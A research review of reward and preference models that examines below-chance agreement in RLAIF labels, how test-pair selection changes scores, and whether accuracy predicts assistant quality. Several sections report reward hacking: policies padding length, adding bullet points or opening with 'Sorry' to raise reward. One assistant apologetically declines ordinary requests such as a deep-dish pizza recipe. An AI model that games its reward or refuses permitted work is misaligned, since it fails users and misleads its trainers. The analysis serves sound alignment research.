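Yang and colleagues' RLAIF-7B preference model agreed with crowdworkers on only 35.6% of harmlessness pairs. Reversing all its choices would raise agreement to 64.4%, apart from any ties, so the model had learned to distinguish the two responses but usually preferred the one crowdworkers judged less harmless.

The preference model's preferences were also very weak, with an average probability of 0.492 for the human-preferred response. A slight bias in the labels could produce both the weak preferences and the below-chance agreement. If the feedback model gave the more harmful response a soft label of 0.51 in nearly every pair, the preference model would learn to rank that response higher nearly every time, but only by a small margin.

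The preference model can also be wrong more often than the labels it was trained on. If the labels favour the more harmful response in 56 of 100 pairs that look alike to the model, it learns to favour that response in all 100. The feedback model's bias therefore doesn't have to be strong, but it does have to favour the response that people rejected fairly consistently.

### Rewarding helpfulness

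Complying with a harmful request often makes a response both more helpful and more harmful. In the paper that introduced the HH dataset, Bai and colleagues tested what happens when a preference model learns to reward only helpfulness or only harmlessness. They trained models on 42,000 human comparisons, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and tested each model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

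Models trained only on helpfulness scored far below chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. People provided all the labels, so a preference model can fall below chance even without bad labels if it is good at recognising the wrong quality.

Training on both kinds of data largely solved the problem, especially for larger models. In a related experiment, increasing the weight on harmlessness in the training loss from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at separating harmful requests from reasonable ones, and so at applying the right standard to each.

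In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the HH data and found the same conflict on newer tests. One test has 100 dangerous requests, where the model should score a refusal higher than an answer. Another has 250 safe requests that contain alarming words, where the answer should score higher.

| HH training data | Accuracy on dangerous requests | Accuracy on safe requests with alarming words |
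|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.2% | 91.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 95.8% | 5.8% |
| Both | 41.6% | 63.9% |

These tests contrast refusals with answers more sharply than most HH pairs do, which probably makes the scores more extreme. Even the models trained on both kinds of data scored below 50% on dangerous requests. One likely reason is that helpfulness data makes up about 73% of HH, by Chehbouni and colleagues' count.

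RLAIF-7B's harmlessness labels may have rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness. Three of the sixteen *Constitutional AI* principles used to produce them explicitly include helpfulness as a criterion, and two more favor the response that "answers the human" in a friendlier or more thoughtful way. Yang and colleagues list this as a possible cause of the low agreement.

The three explicit requests probably don't explain the below-chance agreement on their own. The labels agreed with a preference model trained on human labels 44% of the time. If the feedback model was guessing under the other thirteen principles, its agreement under these three would have to be only 18% to produce that overall rate. It may instead have favoured coherent, cooperative replies whatever the principle said.

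That habit would substantially lower agreement on HH pairs. Chehbouni and colleagues' audit found that 44.5% of the responses people preferred for harmlessness were nonsense, repetition or some other failure to respond usefully. A model that rejected five in six of these responses and guessed at random on the remaining pairs would agree with the human labels about 35% of the time, very close to RLAIF-7B's result.

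### Reacting to the word "harmful"

Yang and colleagues also suggest that a small model asked which response is "less harmful" may pick the more harmful one because it responds to the word "harmful" and misses how "less" changes the meaning. Six of the sixteen principles use the phrase "less harmful", and a model could make the same mistake with two others, which instruct it not to choose toxic or racist responses.

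Difficulty with the wording would help explain why agreement rose from 35.6% with the 7B feedback model to 45.7% with the 30B one, since larger models usually handle negation and comparison better. But larger models are also better at most other parts of the task, so the improvement is only weak evidence for this explanation.

Some more recent evidence suggests that the wording of a comparison can affect a model's answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment with maths problems that were logically equivalent but used different words, such as "more", "less" or "equal". The models' answers shifted towards whichever word the question used. Choosing a harmful response after reading "harmful" is a similar, though not identical, mistake, because a word in the question again pulls the answer towards it.

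### Favouring a position

The feedback model's prompt listed the two responses as options (A) and (B), and Yang and colleagues describe asking about each pair only once. If the model favored one position, that could have affected many labels.

Position bias is unlikely to have reversed the labels, however, because it pulls agreement towards 50%, whether from above or below. Both responses came from the same model and the same prompt, so the better one was equally likely to be in either position. A feedback model that always chose (A) would therefore agree with people 50% of the time. If position decided three-quarters of the labels and the feedback model was right on 80% of the rest, agreement would be 57.5%.

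Agreement can fall below 50% if the order of the responses is related to their quality. For example, if a researcher relabels a dataset that always stores the human-preferred response first, a feedback model that favours the second option will appear to have reversed preferences, even if it would do well on shuffled pairs.

Position bias is still common in recent models:

- *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of 1,120 pairs of answers. The verdicts were inconsistent for 76.2% of pairs with Llama3-8B, 44.4% with Qwen-3-4B and 25.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.
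- *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) made four judges choose between summaries in both orders. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 53%. Tossing a coin would give 50%.
- *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, found 908 comparisons in which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 order-dependent comparisons, and its preference for the second position was much weaker.

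According to the reward modelling survey, position bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality, as RLAIF's pairs often are. Position bias could have hidden some of RLAIF-7B's correct judgments, but something else must have pushed its score below chance.

### Errors in the human labels

The preference model might also have been right where the crowdworkers were wrong, but random mistakes in the human labels can't produce a score below chance unless they affect more than half of the pairs. If they affect fewer, they pull the score towards 50%, which makes a reversed model look less reversed than it is. If 25% of the labels were wrong, a measured accuracy of 35.6% would mean a true accuracy of about 21%.

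An error rate of 25% is plausible, though still far below half. *RLTHF* trained a reward model on the HH labels and flipped the 25% of labels that contradicted the model's predictions. An assistant trained on the resulting labels improved more than one trained on the originals, which suggests that flipping corrected more mistakes than it introduced.

Mistakes that aren't random could lower agreement further. Wrong labels on 14.4% of the pairs would be enough to lower the preference model's score from 50% to 35.6% if they all fell on pairs where it had chosen correctly. This could happen if the crowdworkers and the feedback model had different standards. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues say the human labels probably favoured evasive replies, but they used three principles to instruct the feedback model to avoid preachy, over-reactive or condescending ones.

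The labels can't be reversed overall, because a better feedback model, Lee and colleagues' PaLM 2 L, matched the human choice on 72.1% of harmlessness pairs without training on them. Different standards more plausibly explain part of RLAIF-30B's shortfall. Yang and colleagues found that the assistant trained with RLAIF-30B avoided harm reasonably well despite the preference model's 45.7% agreement, whereas the assistant trained with RLAIF-7B seemed fairly ineffective.

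### Adding worked examples

Few-shot prompting adds worked examples to the labelling prompt, each showing a conversation, a principle, two responses and the correct choice. It raised the preference model's accuracy from 35.6% to 40.6% with LLaMA-7B as the feedback model, and from 45.7% to 57.0% with LLaMA-30B.

Both gains are larger than sampling error would explain, even if the test had only 1,000 pairs. But each figure comes from a single preference model, so some of the difference could reflect variation between training runs.

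The 30B result is strong evidence that the labelling prompt was part of the problem, because the score rose from below chance to above it while the human labels stayed the same. The experiment doesn't isolate what was wrong with the prompt, since the examples could help in several ways. They show that a harmless response should be preferred to a more useful but harmful one, they clarify what "less harmful" means, and they may reduce a tendency to choose the same letter.

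The behaviour of the assistant trained with the 30B few-shot labels suggests that helpfulness is part of the explanation. It answered many different prompts with almost the same apology, saying that it wasn't sure how to help and offering to ask some questions. It replied this way even to a user who had just mentioned taking a flight from Los Angeles to Atlanta. Yang and colleagues suspect that the examples, which were only about harmlessness, weakened the principles that also encourage helpfulness. If so, the same shift could have raised agreement on harmlessness and made the assistant less useful.

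LLaMA-7B's labels still led to a score well below chance. There may have been too few examples to overcome the model's bias toward helpful replies, or it may still have misinterpreted the question. The helpfulness explanation has the strongest evidence overall, because training on helpfulness alone is known to cause this kind of reversal. A wording effect in the smaller model remains plausible but untested.

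### Telling the causes apart

Each possible cause predicts a different result when researchers change one part of the procedure:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Compare labels made with principles that do and don't ask for helpfulness | Agreement is lower with those that do |
| Wording | Ask which response is "more ethical" instead of "less harmful" | Agreement rises above 50% |
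| Position | Label each pair in both orders and average the results | Agreement rises to 50% or more |
| Human labels | Ask new people to relabel a sample without seeing the old labels | The new labels mostly support the preference model |

The existing AI labels may be enough for the first check. Yang and colleagues picked a principle at random for each pair, so their training data contains a randomised experiment if they recorded which principle they used. With about 40,000 pairs, each principle would have roughly 2,500 labels, and the standard error of its agreement rate would be about 1 percentage point. None of the three principles that name helpfulness contains "less harmful", so the same data could also help test the wording explanation.

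This comparison would miss a feedback model that favours helpful replies under every principle. To detect that, researchers could test the harmlessness-trained preference model on the helpfulness pairs. If it agreed with human labels on well over 50% of those pairs but on less than 50% of the harmlessness pairs, that would be a clear sign that it was rewarding helpfulness.

Yang and colleagues did try four principles that were only about harm, asking for the response that was less harmful, less toxic, less offensive or more ethical. The assistant trained with RLAIF-7B still did poorly, and GPT-4 preferred RLCD-7B's responses in 80.3% of comparisons. But three of the four principles name the quality to avoid, so a feedback model that reacts to those words would still have chosen badly. The researchers also didn't report how often the new preference model agreed with people.

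The relabelling check should include pairs where the preference model agreed with the original label as well as pairs where it disagreed. If researchers recheck only the disagreements, corrections can only raise the model's score.

### Does the problem persist?

Overall agreement on harmlessness prompts has not fallen below chance in the HH tests with larger, instruction-trained feedback models. The lowest harmlessness score among Lin and colleagues' preference models was 55%, and there is little reason to expect newer feedback models to do worse at such a basic comparison.

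Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflict in recent reward models. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that reward models disagreed about how to rank responses to harmful requests. QRM-Gemma and Tulu ranked full compliance first whatever the user's motive, while others ranked it lower. Those two models could easily score below chance on pairs where people preferred a refusal to full compliance.

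Some developers now score safety and helpfulness separately. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that combines the two scores, each between 0 and 1. A response with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, so helpfulness can't outweigh a serious safety failure as long as the safety score identifies the failure correctly. A safe but unhelpful response gets a low reward, but the assistant can earn a high helpfulness score by offering a safe alternative when it can't do what the user asked.

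## How does the choice of test pairs change the score?

The same preference model can score very differently on different sets of human-labelled pairs. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, tested one reward model on six sets. Its accuracy was about 63% on Meta's own helpfulness and safety pairs, 71% to 72% on the two parts of the HH dataset, 75.5% on a set of summaries and 80.0% on Stanford's set of online forum posts. This model had trained on all of Meta's helpfulness data, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain its low score on the helpfulness pairs.

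### Responses from better assistants

Bai and colleagues collected the HH comparisons in three stages as their assistants improved. They then tested one preference model, trained on data from all three stages, on held-out pairs from each:

| Source of the responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The initial assistant | 74% |
| The initial assistant, with a preference model picking the best of several drafts (usually 16) | 70% |
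| Assistants trained by reinforcement learning | 67% |

Bai and colleagues concluded that better responses are harder to tell apart, but other differences between the stages may have contributed. The preference model had 86,000 comparisons from the first stage to learn from but only 22,000 from the last. About half of the first stage's comparisons were for harmlessness, and none of the last stage's were.

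Accuracy also fell when the researchers kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and it fell further as they raised the threshold. They suggest that telling good responses apart takes more ability and that the training data contained few very good responses. Selecting pairs this way also makes the test harder, because two responses that score near the top must have similar scores.

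The stage of the conversation mattered much less. Accuracy was slightly higher on the first turn and nearly constant after that, so a test of single questions should give slightly higher scores than one of long conversations.

### Clear and close preferences

Meta's annotators chose the better of two responses and also rated how much better it was. Accuracy depended heavily on that rating:

| Strength of the human preference | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
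|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

If the four ratings had been equally common, the same safety model would have averaged 72.9% instead of 64.5%. Leaving out the weakest preferences, as Bai and colleagues did for the HH dataset, would have raised that average to 78.8%, also without improving the model.

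A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a preference model is right on 95% of clear pairs and 55% of close ones, which is roughly the range for Meta's safety model. On a test with 25% clear pairs, its accuracy is

0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 55% = 65%

On a test with 62.5% clear pairs, it is

0.625 × 95% + 0.375 × 55% = 80%

A better model that is right on 97% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones would score only 69% on the first test. Anyone comparing that score with the weaker model's 80% on the second test would pick the wrong model.

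Close pairs are hard partly because people are unsure about them too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They chose the same response again in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The difference could be chance, since there were only 75 comparisons in all, but it fits the pattern in Meta's data.

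Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, sorted 512 HH pairs by the gap between a reward model's two scores and found a similar pattern. GPT-4's choices matched the human labels on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the widest gaps, but on fewer than half of the pairs with the narrowest gaps. However, the reward model had been trained on the same human labels, so a wide gap may partly indicate that the label was easy to fit.

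Checking whether stronger preferences are more reliable requires a judgment that wasn't used to form the label. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) withholds one annotator's choice and compares it with the others'. When it instead reused the annotations that had formed the label, agreement was 100% at every preference strength, so the comparison did not measure reliability.

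Researchers can have good reasons to test mainly on clear pairs. *Llama 2* argues that accuracy on these pairs matters most for improving the assistant, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only "much better" pairs because people were too inconsistent about the rest. But the score then applies only to clear pairs and will usually be higher than a score on all the pairs the annotators saw.

### When the test responses are older than the policy

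Most responses in the HH dataset came from 52-billion-parameter models that Anthropic had built by early 2022. Chehbouni and colleagues found that many of the preferred harmlessness responses are garbled or unresponsive. A preference model can therefore score higher by recognising garbled text, but this skill is of little use for training a current assistant, whose responses are nearly all fluent.

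Reinforcement learning makes the mismatch worse, because the policy tends to produce more of any kind of response that the preference model overrates. Test pairs from an older assistant may contain hardly any such responses, so the preference model's accuracy on those pairs would stay high.

The comparisons that Anthropic researchers wrote by hand illustrate this risk. The preference model was right on 86% of them, compared with an average of 75% for people in a study by another lab. Yet it was confidently wrong about the three pairs described earlier, in which the better response admitted ignorance. In the pair about US presidential elections, the detailed answer says that there are 270 electors in total and that 250 are enough to win. The real total is 538, and a candidate needs 270. A policy trained against this preference model could learn to write such fluent, detailed and wrong answers,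 and readers could not detect this problem from the 86% average alone.

The earlier turns of a conversation can also differ between the test and real use. Bai and colleagues used preference-model scores on held-out prompts to predict how much crowdworkers would prefer later versions of the assistant, and the predictions were too optimistic. The assistant wrote only the last response to each held-out prompt, in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas the two assistants being compared in the crowdworkers' tests wrote every reply. Scoring the crowdworkers' actual conversations instead removed a significant part of the error.

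The usual remedy is to keep collecting new pairs. *Llama 2* reports that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses unlike those it trained on, so Meta collected new comparisons of responses from the latest version of its assistant before each round of training. A test set needs to be updated in the same way.

Agreement with human labels can be much lower on newer responses. Skywork-Reward-V2's reward models matched more than 70% of the human labels in an internal test set, but models from the same series averaged 58.8% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 wrote the responses. The task was also unusual, because users chose between a response that drew on their stored personal information and one that didn't. The drop therefore can't be attributed to newer assistants alone.

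### Newer tests of helpfulness and harmlessness

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, built a large test with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness:

1. They took prompts mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and sorted them into 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 harmlessness scenarios, such as privacy and self-harm.
2. They dropped prompts that a weak model already handled well.
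3. They collected responses from 14 language models.
4. GPT-4 listed five features that a good response to each prompt should have, then scored every response on a five-point scale.
5. They paired responses with different scores, leaving out gaps of 2.5 points or more because those pairs would be too easy.

The scenario counts add up to 10,067 helpfulness pairs and 7,064 harmlessness pairs. Some harmlessness pairs contain two harmless responses of different quality, so a preference model can't always identify the better response just by recognising a refusal.

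RMB also has a best-of-N test, in which a model passes only if it scores the best response above at least two worse ones. Chance is therefore no higher than one in three. These are the results for five of the 19 models:

| Model | Helpfulness: pairs | Harmlessness: pairs | Helpfulness: best-of-N | Harmlessness: best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 81.4% | 63.9% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 76.4% | 70.5% | 51.8% |
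| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 79.5% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% | 66.1% | 53.6% | 29.9% |

Starling and Eurus are reward models that score each response, while the other three are general language models used as judges. Zhou and colleagues report that the judges sometimes gave neutral answers on harmlessness prompts because of their safety policies, which may explain some of the low scores.

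Averages over all harmlessness prompts hide large differences between scenarios. In scenarios related to sex, some of the best models were right more than 70% of the time, while others did worse than chance. All of them were fairly weak on privacy and intellectual property.

Zhou and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.57 between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of the top ten models, which they interpret as a trade-off. Looking only at the top ten could have produced much of this negative correlation. A model that is mediocre at one task can reach the top ten only by being very good at the other, which tends to make the correlation negative. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between the two pairwise accuracies is about +0.69, so models that were better at judging helpfulness were generally better at judging harmlessness too.

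RMB's gold labels come from GPT-4, which is a bigger limitation for testing AI feedback. Three people compared 200 sampled pairs and agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. A preference model trained on GPT-4's feedback could therefore do well on RMB partly by repeating GPT-4's mistakes. Scores on human labels can be much lower. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.1% on RMB's helpfulness pairs but 61.7% on the English prompts that Frick and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena votes.

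Harmlessness pairs with human labels from 2025 or 2026 seem to be scarce. *CleanRM* (2026) still trains and tests reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a 2024 dataset that covers 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) gives its labellers much more specific rules than the HH crowdworkers had. Under one rule, the shorter of two responses with the same information is better. A preference model that favours longer responses would lose points under this rule, though it might gain some on the HH pairs.

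*VideoRewardBench* (2025) has newer human labels, but for questions about videos. Three annotators judged each safety pair, and the researchers matched the two responses for length so that a model can't do well just by preferring longer or shorter ones. They kept a pair only if the majority preferred a safe response to an unsafe one. Meta similarly left out any of its safety pairs in which annotators had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Such filters remove careless labels, but they also remove cases where people disagree with the developers about which response is better.

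A preference test needs pairs of responses that humans labeled from scratch, which other recent datasets don't provide. *IndicSafe* (2026) has human safety labels for 3,000 individual responses in English and South Asian languages, but not for pairs. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) has preference data for 53,101 prompts that combine images and text, but a language model, Qwen3.5-397B, produced the initial labels.

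The choice of harmful responses can change the result as much as the choice of prompts. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) compared safety judges with human labels on 200 single responses. GPT-5.6 Sol caught one of the ten harmful responses that the paper calls "confident misses", but eight of the nine in the range where the system passes its decision to a second judge. The samples are small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. A test containing only one of these groups would make the same judge look either nearly useless or very good.

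### Pairs that are clear to experts but hard for models

Pairs that are hard for a model can be easier for people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could identify which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the expert labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

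Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both scores and the scores differed by at least 2 points.

This selection greatly increased agreement among researchers. Their initial preferences matched only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident preferences after discussion, and to 83% with the 2-point gap, though the 83% comes from just 18 comparisons. But on the selected pairs, every model except Fable 5 was within the margin of error of chance.

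One reason was that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The order of the proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Scoring each proposal alone avoids the order effect, but Fable 5 matched only 58% of the labels that way.

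With 92 pairs, the standard error of Fable 5's score is about 5 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. The labels may also be unreliable. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Some of the models' apparent mistakes could therefore be reasonable disagreements.

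### What to report with a score

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommend setting out what each can and can't measure. For a preference test, readers need to know:

- which models wrote the responses, when they did so, and how these models compare with the policy that the preference model will train
- the accuracy for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and for each type of harm if there are enough pairs
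- the accuracy and number of pairs at each strength of human preference, along with any pairs the researchers left out, so that readers can work out the score for a different mix
- the instructions that labellers received, how many people judged each pair, and whether an AI system helped to produce the labels
- any overlap between the test pairs and the training data of either the preference model or the feedback model (the HH dataset has been public since 2022, so recent feedback models may well have seen its labels)
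- error bars that allow for pairs from the same conversation, and the variation between training runs if the researchers trained more than one preference model.

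## Does closer agreement with human labels produce a better assistant?

A preference model that agrees with human labels much more often than another usually produces a better assistant. But when two models agree with human labels about equally often, one can still produce a far worse assistant than the other.

Yang and colleagues used each of their preference models to train LLaMA-7B with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. People then compared pairs of assistants on 200 prompts, using a scale from 1 to 8. The researchers converted the ratings so that the two assistants' scores add up to 9, which makes 4.5 a tie. GPT-4 also judged 1,000 prompts per comparison. These are the results for harmlessness:

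| Comparison | Average human ratings | GPT-4 preferred the RLCD assistant |
|---|---|---|
| RLCD-7B and the original LLaMA-7B | 5.44 to 3.56 | 82.8% |
| RLCD-7B and RLAIF-7B | 5.62 to 3.38 | 84.8% |
| RLCD-30B and the original LLaMA-7B | 5.59 to 3.41 | 78.9% |
| RLCD-30B and RLAIF-30B | 4.71 to 4.29 | 60.3% |
| RLCD-30B and few-shot RLAIF-30B | no human ratings | 42.1% |

RLCD-7B beat RLAIF-7B by slightly more than it beat the original LLaMA-7B, so RLAIF training with the smaller feedback model probably did not reduce harm. This is roughly what one would expect from a preference model that agreed with people on 35.6% of harmlessness pairs.

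RLAIF-30B is harder to explain. Its preference model also scored below chance, at 45.7%, yet the assistant was nearly as harmless as RLCD-30B and apparently much less harmful than the original model. The gap between the two assistants in human ratings may be due to chance. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points, the margin of error on each average would be about 0.28, and the average of 4.71 is only 0.21 above a tie. GPT-4 preferred RLCD-30B in 60.3% of comparisons, which is too far from 50% to be chance but still suggests a modest difference.

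The few-shot version of RLAIF-30B agreed with people more often, at 57.0%, and GPT-4 judged its assistant less harmful than RLCD-30B in 57.9% of comparisons. But this assistant gave nearly the same apology to many different prompts. When a user asked how to make a deep-dish pizza, it replied that it knew how but that doing so would take a lot of time. GPT-4 hardly penalised this, preferring the few-shot assistant to RLCD-30B for helpfulness 43.1% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the ordinary RLAIF-30B. A judge who sees one response at a time can't tell that the assistant repeats itself across prompts.

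### Over-optimisation

An agreement test uses a fixed set of responses, but during training the policy writes its own. It can learn to produce more of the responses that the preference model overrates, so the assistant gets worse while its average score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

In early experiments, Yang and colleagues noticed that RLCD quickly learned to begin most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which raised the reward. They removed many mentions of politeness from their prompts to discourage this. When they later tried prompts that asked only for harmlessness, RLCD often produced irrelevant replies. Such replies are rarely harmful, so a preference model could score them highly and still agree with people about which of two responses is less harmful.

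They also found that too many training steps made the assistants somewhat worse. For most tasks they tried between 20 and 80 steps, with six strengths of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and kept the settings that gave the highest average score from the method's own preference model. This procedure can't detect over-optimisation, because an assistant that has learned to exploit the preference model will also score highly.

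Assistants often exploit a reward model by writing longer responses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how Nvidia trained a family of reasoning models, reports that training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the score by making responses longer. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, length was much more stable, and the assistant did better on ArenaHard, an automated test of chat responses. Higher accuracy on RewardBench did not always lead to better ArenaHard results.

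Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, report an even sharper contrast. They trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing a response. The two had almost the same accuracy on three tests:

| Test | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy of RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
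| Frick and colleagues' human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |

The reward rose steadily in both training runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on tests of maths, science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, but the average result of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on these tests.

Lai and colleagues think the difference lies in the reasons behind the choices. In one of their examples, a user says a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained against this model could earn more reward just by adding bullet points. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare the reasons behind each correct choice with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, the reasons didn't match for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40.0% of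 Qwen3-14B's.

### Equal accuracy, different results

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of five responses to a prompt, and three preference models score them:

| Response | True quality | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3.02 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2.98 |

Models X and Y each rank six of the ten possible pairs correctly, so both are 60% accurate. If training continues until the policy writes only the highest-scoring response, using Model X produces an assistant that always gives the best answer, while using Model Y produces one that always gives the worst. Model X misranks only responses that the policy stops writing.

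Model Z ranks every pair correctly, but its scores are so close together that the policy has little to learn from. In a simplified setting, the initial push that training gives to a response is

probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

With Model X, the push towards response 1 is 0.2 × (5 − 3) = 0.4. With Model Z, it is 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, one hundredth as strong.

### The spread of scores

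Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this effect. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. If r and r′ are the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy, it equals

½ × average of (r − r′)²

Accuracy depends only on which of the two scores is higher, so it places no limit on how small the variance can be. The researchers proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

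(reward variance)^(−1/3)

when other things are equal. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score, and it holds even if the reward model is perfectly accurate.

A developer could multiply all of Model Z's scores by 100, but this would also enlarge any differences among responses that the policy rarely writes. A score of −50 for some garbled text, for example, would become −5,000. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so that variance would measure how well each model separates the policy's likely responses rather than just the size of its scores.

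To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They treated scores from another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true measure of quality, and varied how much of the training data came from the policy. They also made an artificial reward model that ranked responses perfectly but gave them scores very close together.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses | Reward variance |
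|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect rankings, compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfectly accurate model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality. The correlation for accuracy was −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

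The negative correlations don't establish a general rule. The researchers included the compressed model to separate accuracy from variance, and they note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. The advantage of a less accurate model can also be temporary. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under such a model and could fall because of reward hacking.

High variance doesn't guarantee a better assistant either. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but true quality didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between starting policies, so no single ranking of reward models could have been right for every policy.

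The table above is directly relevant to tests that use the HH dataset, because other models wrote the responses in it. The reward model that did best on other models' responses was the worst of the first three on the policy's own. RLAIF-30B's preference model may have had the opposite pattern, with many of its mistakes on pairs unlike those it was trained on. Yang and colleagues didn't measure its accuracy on the policy's responses, so this is a guess.

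Assigned probability also increases when a model scores the human-preferred response much higher than the other, but it can't replace reward variance because it depends on the score gaps within human-labelled test pairs. Reward variance depends on the gaps between the policy's own responses, regardless of how the model ranks them.

### Errors that do no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sorted reward errors by their effect on training. A wrong score below the policy's average usually does no harm, because training makes that response rarer. The exception is a response of the highest quality, which the policy then fails to learn. A wrong score also has little effect if the policy almost never writes the response, because the formula for the initial push gives a near-zero push to a response with near-zero probability.

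Some errors can even help. Suppose the best response has a quality of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a quality of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a quality of −1. If the reward model scores every response correctly, the average score is −0.62, and the initial pushes are

best: 0.01 × (1 + 0.62) = 0.016

mediocre: 0.20 × (0.8 + 0.62) = 0.284

The push towards the mediocre response is more than 17 times stronger than the push towards the best one. The policy soon writes the mediocre response nearly all the time and then has little chance to discover anything better. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response as −1, the average falls to −0.98. The best response still gets a push of 0.020, while the mediocre one gets −0.004, so the policy moves directly towards the best response. Shang and colleagues proved that a policy can stay stuck on a mediocre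 response for arbitrarily long when the best response starts out rare enough.

The same mechanism means a moderately wrong score can do harm. If a bad response is common and gets a mediocre score, training can stall on that response even though the best response has the highest score.

These proofs cover a single prompt and a much simpler kind of policy than a language model. To see whether the idea was useful in practice, the researchers designed a measure called harm-aware accuracy. It counts a pair as correct if the rejected response scores below either the preferred response or the policy's average score for that prompt. If the preferred response scores 1.0, the rejected one 1.5 and the policy's average is 2.0, the pair is an error under ordinary accuracy but correct under harm-aware accuracy.

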